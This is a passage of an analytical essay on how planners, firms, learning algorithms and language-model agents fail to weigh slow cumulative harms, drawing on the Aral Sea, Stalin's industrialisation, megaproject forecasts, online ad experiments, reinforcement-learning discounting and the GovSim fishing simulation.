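The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom had warned in a preface to the paper that he had left out important factors, including the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake. Including the 10^14 future people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 0.15%, assuming that those people will exist unless AI causes extinction and that AI would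 not lengthen their lives. At today's life expectancy of 73, they would live more than 7,000 trillion years in total, whereas eight billion people gaining 1,360 years each would gain about 11 trillion.

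## Soviet irrigation, Soviet industrialisation and the record of large projects

Planners seldom leave a calculation clear enough to check against the results. The Soviet irrigation of Central Asia is an exception, because the experts behind it foresaw that it would shrink the Aral Sea and judged the irrigation worth the loss. Soviet industrialisation in the 1930s is harder to assess. It imposed hardship on one generation in the name of later ones, and economists have tried to work out whether the later gains were large enough to justify it.

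### A cubic metre for cotton or for the sea

The Aral Sea, a salt lake in the deserts of Central Asia, was the fourth largest lake in the world in 1960. Two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, flow into it and none flows out, so its water leaves by evaporation. Like the pollutant in a lake, the sea settles at the size where losses equal additions. From 1926 to 1960 the rivers brought about 55 cubic kilometres of water a year, and evaporation removed about 0.85 metres a year more than rain replaced. At that rate, the inflow balanced the net loss from about 65,000 square kilometres of water, which was roughly the sea's area.

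According to Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988), Soviet planners preparing a major expansion of irrigation in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that diverting river water would shrink the sea. A number of experts thought this worthwhile because a cubic metre of river water would be worth far more on the fields than in the sea. They compared the gains from irrigated farming with the sea's tangible economic benefits, presumably fish above all. Some thought it desirable for the sea to shrink to a small remnant of brine.

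United Nations University's *Societal recognition of the Aral Sea problem* traces the idea to the Russian climatologist Alexander Voeikov, who in 1908 called the sea a blunder of nature. In the mid-1920s, water experts in Central Asia proposed lowering the sea to farm its bed, without studying what else might change.

Past experience was also misleading. Between 1900 and 1960 the irrigated area in the basin grew from 3 million to 5 million hectares, and the sea hardly changed. The rivers had always lost about half their water on the way, much of it to floods and reed beds in their deltas. As farmers took more, the deltas flooded less and lost less, so about as much water as before reached the sea. By the 1960s this saving had run out, and further withdrawals reduced the flow to the sea by nearly their full volume. The harm was therefore extremely convex in the amount of water withdrawn.

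Comparing one cubic metre of water in two uses also leaves out how long the harm lasts. Water that never reaches the sea leaves it smaller the next year too, and the loss is made up only because a smaller sea evaporates less. Between 1960 and 1987, each cubic kilometre lost shrank the surface by about 38 square kilometres, which reduced evaporation by about 0.034 cubic kilometres a year, so the loss fades by roughly 3.4% a year. By the formula for a fading harm, a first-year harm of 1 has a present value of 1/(0.03 + 0.034), or about 16, at a discount rate of 3%, and nearly 10 at 7%.

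### The crust that never formed

Many experts dismissed the side effects. Some claimed that the sea hardly influenced the weather beyond its shore. Others made a plausible-sounding chemical argument that little salt would blow off the exposed bed. As the water became saltier, they reasoned, it would first deposit calcium salts, which do little harm to plants. The more toxic sodium salts would come later, but ordinary salt would form a hard crust that the wind could not lift. Some optimists suggested farming the dried bed. A few scientists warned of serious damage, and Micklin judged in 1988 that even their predictions had been too mild.

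| | 1960 | Start of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface level (metres) | 53.4 | 40.5 |
| Area (square kilometres) | 68,000 | 41,000 |
| Volume (cubic kilometres) | 1,090 | 374 |
| Salt per litre (grams) | 10 | 27 |

In 27 years the Aral Sea had lost 40% of its area and 66% of its volume. The exposed bed held toxic salts as well as milder ones, and researchers had found no sign of a crust. Satellite images first showed major salt storms in 1975, with plumes up to 500 kilometres long. By one estimate, 43 million tonnes of salt fell each year on 150,000 to 200,000 square kilometres of surrounding land, an average of two to three tonnes per hectare annually.

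The fishery had landed 48,000 tonnes in 1957. By the early 1980s, 20 of the 24 native fish species had disappeared and the commercial catch was zero. The jobs that depended on the fishery, reportedly 60,000 in the 1950s, were lost too. Canneries in the former ports stayed open by processing expensive fish from the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic.

Other losses were further removed from anything the planners had counted. The water table around the sea sank, and wells and springs dried up. In the Amu Darya delta, the area of hayfields and pastures shrank by 81% between 1960 and 1980, and the harvest of muskrat skins fell from 650,000 a year to 2,500. Of the 173 animal species that once lived around the sea, 38 survived. Summers became warmer and winters colder. The growing season in the northern part of the delta shortened by about ten days, which forced cotton plantations to switch to rice, a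 crop that needs especially large amounts of water.

Some of the worst harm was to health. Kenneth Frederick reported in *Resources* magazine in January 1991 that typhoid had increased almost thirtyfold in fifteen years and hepatitis sevenfold. More than 50 of every 1,000 infants in the region died, compared with 23 in the Soviet Union as a whole. The shrinking of the sea did not cause all of this. Pesticides from the cotton fields contaminated drinking water, and in Karakalpakstan, at the lower end of the Amu Darya, United Nations University found that the public water supply reached only 33% of the population. But the pesticide contamination also resulted from growing cotton, and the planners did not include it in their comparison.

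### Was it a mistake by the planners' own standard?

Much of the damage fell on farming, which the planners did count. A 1983 study put losses along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles a year, 42% of them in agriculture and 31% in fisheries. Irrigation also damaged the fields it watered, because poor drainage raised the groundwater and brought salt up to the roots. Frederick calculated that in 1987 the region grew 7% less cotton than in the late 1970s, on 15% more land. Even an official who cared only about crops should have wanted to know all this in advance. By contrast, an official with a cotton target could ignore the loss of muskrats and wild boar without undermining that target.

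Treating unmeasured harms as zero was a larger error than discounting. Most of the damage came within three decades, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss in year 25 keeps 48% of its weight, so high discounting doesn't explain the decision.

That still doesn't prove that the irrigation cost more than it was worth. Micklin warns that no accurate damage figures exist. A Soviet magazine article put the yearly loss for the whole region at 1.5 to 2 billion rubles, without explaining how it reached that estimate. The rivers were then delivering about 50 cubic kilometres a year less than before 1960, partly because of drought, so the loss comes to three or four kopecks per cubic metre of reduced flow. The 1983 figure, which covers a smaller area, comes to about a fifth of a kopeck. Against these losses, irrigated land produced more than 90% of the harvest in a basin of nearly 40 million people.

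Planners had alternatives other than a complete ban on irrigation, however. In the early 1980s only about 60% of the water taken from the rivers was used effectively in the fields, the lowest share in the Soviet Union. A slower expansion would have let planners test the theory about the crust on a small area of seabed and kept open the option of stopping.

### The forecast of 1975

By 1975 the Aral Sea had fallen more than four metres. According to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*, a government commission concluded that the sea would eventually become a small, extremely salty reservoir if irrigation continued at current levels. The commission predicted a level of 46.3 metres and a salt content of 1.8% for 1990, but the actual figures were 38 metres and 3%. Two other sources together also imply a level of about 38 metres in 1990. Micklin puts the sea at 40.5 metres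 at the start of 1987, and ILEC's *Northern Aral Sea* gives an average fall of 88 centimetres a year for 1986 to 1990.

The commission therefore expected the sea to fall about 3 more metres in fifteen years, but it fell about 11. The forecast for 1990 assumed improvements in irrigation that never happened. For the sea to fall only 3 metres, the rivers would have had to deliver nearly 40 cubic kilometres a year. *The Aral in Crisis*, a translated Soviet text, gives the actual average as 16.1 in the 1970s and 4.2 from 1981 to 1984. The commission assumed that its successors would use less water, though nothing obliged them to, much as a present-biased agent always plans to stop next year.

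Critics had little chance to correct such errors. According to United Nations University, the authorities banned open discussion once the problems became apparent and allowed publication only in the classified press. When government researchers sent the Communist Party a full report on the damage in 1983, only the minister in charge of irrigation replied, and he rejected it.

The sea continued to shrink after the Soviet Union broke up. In the summer of 2014 its eastern basin dried out completely, leaving 10% of the 1960 area and 4% of the volume, according to *The Aral Sea*, a 2020 review. Water has since returned to the eastern basin seasonally, but the deeper western basin reached a record low in June 2018. The north has partly recovered. Kazakhstan completed a dam in 2005 to hold water there, and EncycloReader reports that salinity has dropped and fish have returned.

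### Stalin's industrialisation as a sacrifice for the future

In 1928 Stalin began the first five-year plan and forced peasants into collective farms. The state took their grain at well below market prices and used it to feed industrial workers or to pay for imported machinery. Defenders of these policies have argued that they were brutal but turned a backward country into a modern one.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, tested the economic part of that claim. Their model has two sectors, agriculture and everything else, and a representative household that needs a minimum amount of food and values further consumption logarithmically. They calculated how a frictionless economy would allocate labour and investment, then measured how far Russia departed from this under the tsars (1885–1913) and under Stalin (1928–1940).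 These gaps represent obstacles such as the village communes that made it hard for peasants to leave the land.

For comparison, they simulated a Russia in which the tsarist obstacles and productivity trends continued. They also projected Stalin's economy beyond 1940 as if the Second World War had not happened. They expressed the difference in welfare as a percentage of consumption in every year.

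Stalin's policies made people worse off from 1928 to 1940 by the equivalent of 24.1% of their consumption. Someone born in 1940 gained the equivalent of 16.5% of their consumption over their lifetime. For a person born in 1928, who lives for ever in the model, the early losses and later gains almost cancel out, leaving a net loss of 1.0%.

The last figure is close to a weighted average of the other two. The model's discount factor is 0.96, which means a pure time preference rate of 4.2% a year. At that rate, the first 13 years carry 41% of the total weight and the years after 1940 carry 59%, so the average is a loss of about 0.2%. Treating the loss and the gain as constant in every year gives a rough idea of how the result changes with other rates.

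| Pure time preference | Overall result, no end to the horizon | Year in which gains overtake losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +16.5% | 1959 |
| 1.5% | +9.4% | 1966 |
| 3% | +3.5% | 1980 |
| 4.2% | −0.2% | never |
| 7% | −7.3% | never |

The break-even rate is about 4.1%, just below the one the model uses. At Nordhaus's 1.5% the policies produce a substantial net gain, and at Stern's 0.1% the gain is about 16%. At any of these rates, a planner who looked no further than 1940 would count only the loss.

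Most of the gain in the table was also projected for a future that did not occur, because the war intervened and the Soviet Union ended in 1991. Cheremukhin and colleagues call their projections for the years after 1940 "more speculative".

### The famine and the purges

None of these figures includes deaths from famine and repression, so the researchers describe their result as a lower bound on the loss. Because farmland is limited, a smaller population has more output per head in their model. A direct comparison would have counted the population loss as a benefit of Stalin's rule, so they gave the tsarist economy the same population as the Soviet one.

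Suppose, for illustration, that a famine after four or five years kills 3% of the population and that each victim loses 40 years of life. If a year of life is worth only a year's average consumption, the deaths lower the result for someone born in 1928 by another 2 points at the model's discount rate. If it is worth six times as much, the ratio Jones used for the United States, they lower it by 12. A planner would then need a lower discount rate to approve the policy, and someone who accepts a constraint against killing would reject it whatever the discount rate.

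Excluding the war has the opposite effect, because the model can't include a benefit claimed by Stalin's defenders, who say that his industry made victory over Nazi Germany possible.

### Compared with what?

The choice of alternative matters at least as much as the discount rate. Cheremukhin and colleagues compared Stalin's policies with several alternatives, including a continuation of the New Economic Policy, which had allowed limited markets between 1921 and 1928, and a Russia in which obstacles and productivity changed as they did in Japan.

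| Alternative to Stalin's policies | 1928–1940 | Born in 1928 | Born in 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsarist economy continues | −24.1% | −1.0% | +16.5% |
| The same, starting with the capital of 1928 | −10.1% | +5.3% | +16.9% |
| New Economic Policy, slow productivity growth | −3.7% | +0.2% | +3.2% |
| New Economic Policy, 2% productivity growth in industry | −9.8% | −20.1% | −27.7% |
| Japan's path | −41.3% | −31.0% | −22.7% |

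In the second row, both economies start with the machinery and buildings Russia had in 1928, after a world war and a civil war. This is arguably a fairer test of Stalin's economic policies, which did not cause the earlier destruction, and it turns the small loss for someone born in 1928 into a gain. Compared with Japan, even people born in 1940 lose, so no positive discount rate could justify the policy.

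Much of the hardship was not an investment. Farm productivity fell by about a fifth between 1928 and 1932, after the state had exiled or killed many of the most capable farmers and removed the incentive to work. Peasants lost or slaughtered their animals, and available horsepower fell from 27 million to 16 million. Factories then had to build tractors to replace the animals, which took half of the country's high-quality steel by 1932. The later gains came from other changes, mainly the removal of barriers to investment and to leaving the village. Even a perfectly patient planner would have wanted those changes without the collapse in farming. Cheremukhin and colleagues answer the question in their title with a "definitive 'no'".

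### Two thousand projects

Two disasters are easy to find in the history of central planning, so a fairer test is to take a large number of projects and compare what their planners promised with what the projects delivered.

Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) does this for 2,062 public investments of eight types, including dams, bridges, roads and railways. On weighted average, construction costs were 43% higher than planned and first-year benefits were 17% lower. With these errors, a project with forecast benefits of 1.5 times its cost would deliver only 1.5 × 0.83/1.43, or 0.87 times its cost, and lose money. It would need a forecast ratio of at least 1.72 to break even. Dams had the largest average cost overrun, given as 96% in the main results and 85% in the text.

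The forecasts for these projects are mostly too optimistic, a pattern that random error would not explain. Flyvbjerg and Bester attribute it to biased forecasting. The optimiser's curse would add to the bias, because governments choose projects partly for their promising forecasts.

Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, accepts that the errors are large and systematic but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. A project can fall short of its forecasts and still be worth building. The database gives only the ratio of actual to forecast results, so it can't show whether benefits exceeded costs. It counts construction costs but not maintenance, and it measures the benefits of transport projects by first-year traffic, which may later grow.

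Suppose a railway is forecast to cost 100 and bring benefits of 20 a year for 25 years. With average forecasting errors, it costs 143 and brings 16.6 a year. Those benefits have a present value of 259 at a discount rate of 4% and 151 at 10%, so they exceed the cost at either rate. At 4%, they cover the cost by the eleventh year, so a planner with a ten-year horizon would have rejected the railway. If the forecast benefits had been only 10 a year, the same errors would have left them below the cost at both rates.

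Välilä ran 1,000 such calculations, with random discount rates between 4% and 10% and with promised first-year benefits between 10% and 50% of construction cost. The average project's benefits exceeded its costs in 87.5% of them. Rapid bus lines, the worst type, did so in 51%, but the database includes only six.

These results depend heavily on the assumed benefits. At the middle of his range, 30% a year, a project's expected benefits are 4.7 times its cost at a 4% discount rate, which leaves a great deal of room for error. Välilä, who works for the European Investment Bank, concedes that the expected benefits of major infrastructure may be less than 10% a year. His calculations show that forecast errors alone don't prove waste, but they don't show how many real projects were worthwhile. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the full analysis after completion, which rarely happens.

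Neither side's figures are much help in assessing cumulative harm. Välilä thinks the database probably leaves out effects on third parties, such as pollution. The Karakum Canal, which carried water 1,300 kilometres west from the Amu Darya, took less than 1 cubic kilometre a year at first and more than 14 by 1986. None of that water reached the Aral Sea, but a database that measured only the canal's construction cost and the demand for its water might have recorded it as a success.

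### When ignorance helps

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulties could be fortunate. His main example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, which relied on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo elsewhere and looked for faster-growing species, and the mill survived and employed thousands. If planners had foreseen the trouble with such a project, Hirschman wrote in 1967, "they probably would never have touched it". He argued that people also underestimate their ability to solve problems, so the two errors can cancel out, and he called this the Hiding Hand. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) points out that Hirschman knew this had limits, and that a badly chosen project could lose money.

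In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's Hiding Hand by asking whether unexpected benefits usually exceed unexpected costs. On average they do not, since most projects cost more and deliver less than expected. He also accused Hirschman of picking a handful of successful cases and generalising from them. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, replied that Flyvbjerg was attacking a straw man, and Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objected to the test's method. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg agreed that the Hiding Hand exists but found it in only a fifth of projects. Only 327 of the 2,062 projects have data on both costs and benefits, so that share rests on far fewer cases than the full sample.

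Some large projects do pay off. Flyvbjerg and Bester themselves cite the Great Belt bridge, which joins the Danish islands of Zealand and Funen, and the Karlsruhe–Bretten railway in Germany as examples.

If only a fifth of projects succeeded, starting them all could still be better than starting none, provided the successes were large. Suppose five projects each cost 150 instead of the 100 that their planners expected. Four bring benefits of 90 and the fifth brings 400. Together they cost 750 and return 760, a net gain of 10. But a planner who foresaw both costs and benefits would build only the fifth project and gain 250. Ignorance of the costs helps only when planners would otherwise foresee the costs but miss the benefits. Flyvbjerg's data can't show how often that happens, because they contain no projects that an accurate cost estimate stopped.

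Hirschman's argument also works best when the people who face the difficulty have the power and the motive to solve it. The mill's managers needed pulp, but the fishermen and delta farmers around the Aral Sea could not order anyone upstream to use less water. Soviet engineers did respond to the crisis with a plan for a 2,500-kilometre canal to bring water from Siberian rivers, but its main purpose was to provide more water for irrigation, and the government halted the project in 1986.

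## Systems that learn from short feedback

Many systems act without the kind of forecast that Soviet planners had of what irrigation would do to the Aral Sea. They try something, measure the result and do more of whatever scored well, so a harm can influence what they do only if it shows up in the measurements.

Suppose a firm tests the act in the running example, which has a one-off benefit of 20 and a permanent harm of 1 a year. It acts in one town and compares the results with a similar town where it does nothing. After five years the first town is ahead by 15, and it would fall behind only after more than twenty years. A firm that adopts whatever is ahead after five years will therefore adopt the act, even if it cares about every future year equally. It never chose a discount rate, but its decision rule gives zero weight to anything that happens after the trial.

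A longer trial doesn't help if the harm falls equally on both towns. If the act pollutes a lake that both towns drink from, they lose the same amount, and the comparison shows a benefit of 20 however long the trial runs.

### Nine levels of advertising on Pandora

Online companies run trials like this all the time, usually for days or weeks. Pandora, an American internet radio service that pays for free music with advertising, ran one for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports how almost 35 million listeners responded. Between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned some listeners to one of nine levels of advertising and kept a large control group at the usual level. The nine groups had three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Each listener stayed in the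 same group throughout.

Pandora couldn't always find an ad to fill a break, and it varied the number of ads only in its mobile app. The highest group therefore heard roughly 5.0 ads an hour and the lowest roughly 2.7, a smaller difference than Pandora had intended.

At first the groups listened for almost the same number of hours. The gap between them widened for about a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. In the first month, 1% more ads lowered listening by about 0.02%, compared with 0.07% by the end, so a one-month trial would have missed about two thirds of the effect.

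Shorter listening sessions accounted for only 18% of the final decline. Another 42% came from people who listened on fewer days, and 40% from people who had stopped using Pandora. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a small change in the number of ads, and more time to change their habits.

Pandora let the researchers publish on the understanding that they would not discuss what the company should do. Their figures suggest that the slow loss of listening was too small to make extra ads unprofitable by itself. If Pandora plays 10% more ads per hour, people will hear 9.8% more ads in total according to the one-month figure, and 9.2% more according to the long-run figure. The difference would matter if the extra ads brought in little revenue. Suppose 10% more ads raised revenue per hour by only 0.5%, because advertisers paid little for the extra slots. Pandora would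 see listening fall by 0.2% in a one-month trial and approve the change, although the eventual loss of 0.7% would outweigh the gain.

Pandora later varied the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, found that the effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions to the ad-free version settled in under six months. More ads persuade some listeners to pay, so a six-month trial records all the gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening. Such a trial is biased in favour of more ads, and adding more listeners would not remove the bias.

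### Identical treatment after the trial

A longer trial is also harder to interpret because the two groups see different things every day, so a difference in their behaviour combines their reaction to today's page with what they have learned over the previous months. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied this problem for the ads on Google's search pages. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which the researchers call ads blindness, and good ads make people more willing to click. But these learned changes are small compared with the direct effect of showing more ads. The direct effect also varies with the seasons and with Google's other changes to the page, and this variation can easily hide the learned changes.

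Google solved this by ending the trial and then giving both groups identical treatment. Any difference that remains must come from their earlier experience. Suppose a page with three ads at first draws 30% more clicks than a page with two. Three months later, everyone sees two ads, and the people who used to see three click 6% less often than the others. If they are equally reluctant to click when there are three ads, the three-ad page draws 1.30 × 0.94 ≈ 1.22 times as many clicks in the long run, a gain of 22% instead of 30%.

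This method gives no result until the trial ends, which may take months. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes a way to track the learning during the trial. Every day, Google picks a new random group of users who normally see the old page and shows them the new one for that day only. They see the same page as the long-term group but have almost no experience of it, so any difference between the two groups comes from experience. In ten such trials, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then more slowly as it approached a new level.

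Google also used its long-term trials to build a formula that predicts a change's lasting effect from measurements available soon after the change. It works like a shadow price, because it counts later damage against a quick decision. But the formula is based on few observations, because each one requires a trial of about three months.

Because of this research, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for both users and the business, and that the belief that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run. This is a company's account of its own decision, but such a large cut was costly enough to suggest that Google believed the measurement. Hohnhold and colleagues also acknowledge that trials that divide users into groups are poorly suited to measuring effects on advertisers and publishers,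 because those effects, like the pollution in the lake, spread beyond one group.

### Facebook with and without advertising

Two experiments on Facebook seem to show much less slow damage. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads in 2022. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum between $5 and $100, and told them the offer might be real. The median person wanted $31.04 if they saw ads and $31.95 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18.

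People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, perhaps because the ads led them to other sites. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore consider time spent there a poor measure of whether ads make users worse off.

The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month. If ads drive people away, as they did on Pandora, those who disliked them most may already have left. When ads drive people away, their friends also lose something, whether or not those friends see ads, so comparing users with and without ads cannot show this loss. Five of the seven researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, during the study.

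*Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without Facebook's involvement. The researchers recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension, which hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on Facebook over the next six weeks, and the effect on their overall activity did not grow over nineteen weeks. The researchers concluded that people are highly insensitive to the number of ads.

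The results look less contradictory on a common scale. The last column shows the change in use divided by the change in ads relative to the usual number.

| Experiment | Time since the change | Fall in use for each 1% more ads |
|---|---|---|
| Pandora | 1 month | 0.02% |
| Pandora | 21 months | 0.07% |
| Facebook, most ads hidden | 6 weeks | 0.07% |
| Facebook, no ads since joining | up to 9 years | 0.09% |

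Facebook users responded about as strongly as Pandora listeners eventually did, but much sooner, probably partly because people notice immediately when most of the ads disappear from a page, whereas an extra ad or two per hour of music is easy to miss. A further slow change of a few per cent would also be hard to detect with so few participants and only nineteen weeks, much less than the year that Pandora's listeners needed.

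Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did find a large slow effect when they changed the quality of the ads. For another group, the extension replaced each user's ads with ads meant for someone else, and in the long run this group spent 13% less time on Facebook. Google had also found that the quality of the ads people had seen determined whether they learned to ignore them. The experiments suggest that extra ads do modest damage and that badly chosen ads may do more. They also show that the damage appears at very different speeds on different services, so a company can't know in advance how long its trial needs to be.

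### How far a discount factor reaches

Reinforcement learning automates this kind of trial and error. A program acts in a series of steps, receives rewards and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that preceded high total rewards. Most of these programs discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor close to 1 for each step of delay. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* that a factor of 0.99 is common in simulated robotics, and that a reward 1,000 steps away then keeps only about 0.00004 of its weight.

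| Discount factor | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps | Weight after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.9975 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1% per step, rather than per year. A robot that takes ten steps a second completes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

Programmers use a discount factor of 0.99 because it makes training more stable, not because they think a reward in two minutes is worthless. The total reward over thousands of steps varies so much from one attempt to the next that it is hard to tell which actions helped. Discounting removes most of this variation, but it also removes the distant consequences. The British Treasury chose its discount rate to express a view about the future, whereas the designers of these robots often want the highest undiscounted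 total, so when discounting changes what a robot does, the change is a mistake by their own standard.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot has up to 2,000 steps to reach fifteen zones, each with its own deadline, and a single missed deadline ends the attempt. They trained the robots with a popular method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Robots trained without discounting did worse than robots trained with a discount factor of 0.99, even though the final score was undiscounted. The researchers then changed the method so that the program also estimated how unpredictable its future reward was, and learned more cautiously where that reward was very unpredictable. With this change, robots trained without discounting clearly beat those trained with it at the task with deadlines. Discounting had made the robots easier to train but had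 kept them from finding better routes.

### A bricklayer's knees

A program can also fail to learn about slow damage even when it doesn't discount. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) used PPO without discounting to train programs to plan a bricklayer's career from age 16 to 65. Each year, the program divides its time among seven activities and decides how hard to work at each. Laying blocks pays best and damages the knees most.

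The simulation tracks two kinds of wear. General damage rises from 0 towards 1 and reduces the worker's output only once it passes 0.3. The condition of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, starts at 1 and falls. Below 0.6 it wears out faster and faster, so the same strain does 30% more harm at 0.5 and 60% more at 0.4. The program can't observe either quantity and instead receives a pain signal that barely changes while damage is low. The career also ends early if the worker has spent less than 15% of the past five years laying blocks, since the worker then no longer counts as a bricklayer.

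Maass and Janzen trained twenty programs, whose careers ended at an average age of 27.8, all because of the 15% rule. General damage had reached only 0.16 by then, too little to affect output, so this failure is weak evidence about slow damage. Each program had broken a rule about its recent past, which it could not observe.

The researchers then lengthened the programs' horizon by letting careers continue after a breach of the rule during training. Programs instead received a fixed penalty for each year in which they spent less than 15% of their time laying blocks. This let them train on the later years, but in the final test, with the rule back in force, careers ended even earlier, at age 24.7 on average. Half of the twenty programs' careers had ended by 21, the earliest age at which the rule applies. Maass and Janzen attribute this to the penalty, which was the same at 14% as at zero,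 so a program that spent almost no time laying blocks gained nothing by doing slightly more. These programs also used a different training method that included practice in a copy of the simulation, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole difference.

When the researchers fixed the division of time with a constraint instead of the penalty, all ten programs worked until age 65 and had to learn only how hard to work. Eight of them started at full effort and steadily cut back to about a fifth of that by age 60.

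For comparison, Maass and Janzen calculated the best plan directly. They began with the last year and found the best effort for every possible condition of the knee. They then used those answers to solve the year before, and so on back to age 16. This took less than two hours on a single processor. The resulting plan calls for gentle effort from the start and leaves the meniscus at 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the eight programs. If wear did not speed up below 0.6, this gap would disappear.

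Knee health is an imperfect measure of success, because a bricklayer who never lifted anything would keep healthy knees but earn nothing. Maass and Janzen argue that in their simulation, among workers who reach 65, healthier knees go with a higher lifetime reward. But in a later experiment, one program worked even more gently than the calculated plan and ended with the meniscus at 0.85. So either the calculated plan was not quite the best, or healthier knees don't always mean a higher reward. The first explanation is possible because the plan was limited to efforts between 20% and 80%. The gap of 0.271 is therefore less certain than its three decimal places suggest.

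More experience of late careers did not help. Programs that trained on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years mostly learned the same schedule and ended with the same knees. Within the first 1% of training, the eight programs had all settled on full effort at the start of the career. When the researchers began training with effort set near 20%, four of ten programs avoided the pattern, up from two, and the other six soon returned to full effort. Unlike the agent with the two-step look-ahead, these programs failed even when they could see the whole career.

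### When the first adjustment favours full effort

Maass and Janzen used a smaller model to explain why programs commit so early. A career lasts T years. Each year the worker chooses high effort, e_H, or low effort, e_L. Damage d starts at 0 and rises each year by k times the effort chosen. A year's pay is w × (1 − d)², where w is the effort raised to the power 0.6. The untrained program chooses each effort level with equal probability.

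High effort in the first year brings extra pay of w_H − w_L. It also leaves the worker with k × (e_H − e_L) more damage in each of the T − 1 later years. An extra unit of damage lowers a year's pay by at most 2w, because (1 − d)² never falls faster than 2 for each unit of d. If w̄ is the average of w_H and w_L, the later loss is therefore at most 2(T − 1) × w̄ × k × (e_H − e_L). High effort in the first year must give the higher total if the extra pay exceeds this limit, which is true whenever T is less than

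T* = 1 + (w_H − w_L)/(2 × w̄ × k × (e_H − e_L))

The training method makes an action more likely if higher totals follow it, so for careers shorter than T*, the first adjustment is towards high effort on average. Maass and Janzen use efforts of 1 and 0.05 for the bricklayer and damage of 0.075 a year at full effort. The extra pay is then 0.83 and w̄ is 0.58, so T* is about 11 years.

This condition covers only the average direction of the first adjustment, so it doesn't show that training ends at full effort. It also doesn't show that the adjustment is a mistake. For careers shorter than T*, high effort in the first year does increase total pay, even after counting all the later damage, as long as later effort remains random.

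Most of the careers in the experiment were also much longer than 11 years. Maass and Janzen reply that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so programs may commit to full effort in longer careers too. They are right, because 2w overstates the loss once damage has built up. But adding up the actual losses in the small model extends the result only to careers of 15 years. In longer careers, high effort in the first year leads to losses greater than its gain. In a 49-year career, the gain is 0.83 and the later losses total about 1.0. The average first adjustment would then be towards low effort, the opposite of what eight of the ten programs learned. Something else in the full simulation must explain their behaviour, perhaps that damage there causes no loss until it passes 0.3.

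Maass and Janzen found a similar but weaker pattern in a simulated 20-season basketball career, where four out of ten programs started at full effort and the gap in final knee condition was 0.15. Both careers use the same simulator and the same rule for accelerating wear. The second experiment therefore shows that the results hold under different parameters, but an independently built simulation might give different results.

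### Language models sharing a lake

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on a great deal of text about overfishing, so they could in principle predict slow damage without learning it from their own results. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five copies of a model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish stock collapses permanently.

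Each fisher can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If everyone takes 12 instead, the first month looks like a success to anyone who judges by the catch, but only 40 tons remain, and they grow back to only 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake. Each fisher ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 from a year of taking 10.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for all twelve months in 53% of runs, while many smaller models destroyed it in the first month. The researchers attributed most failures to the models being unable to work out how their choices would affect the group in the long term. Survival improved significantly when the researchers prompted the models to consider what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

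Later results look better at first. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four equal agents a similar pool that doubles each round, and several models preserved it in every run. One of them was GPT-4o, the same model tested in GovSim, so this game must be easier. That may be partly because agents also earn money from whatever they leave in the pool. Taking one unit pays an agent 1, while leaving it pays every agent 0.75 in the same round, so restraint is rewarded immediately, unlike in GovSim's lake.

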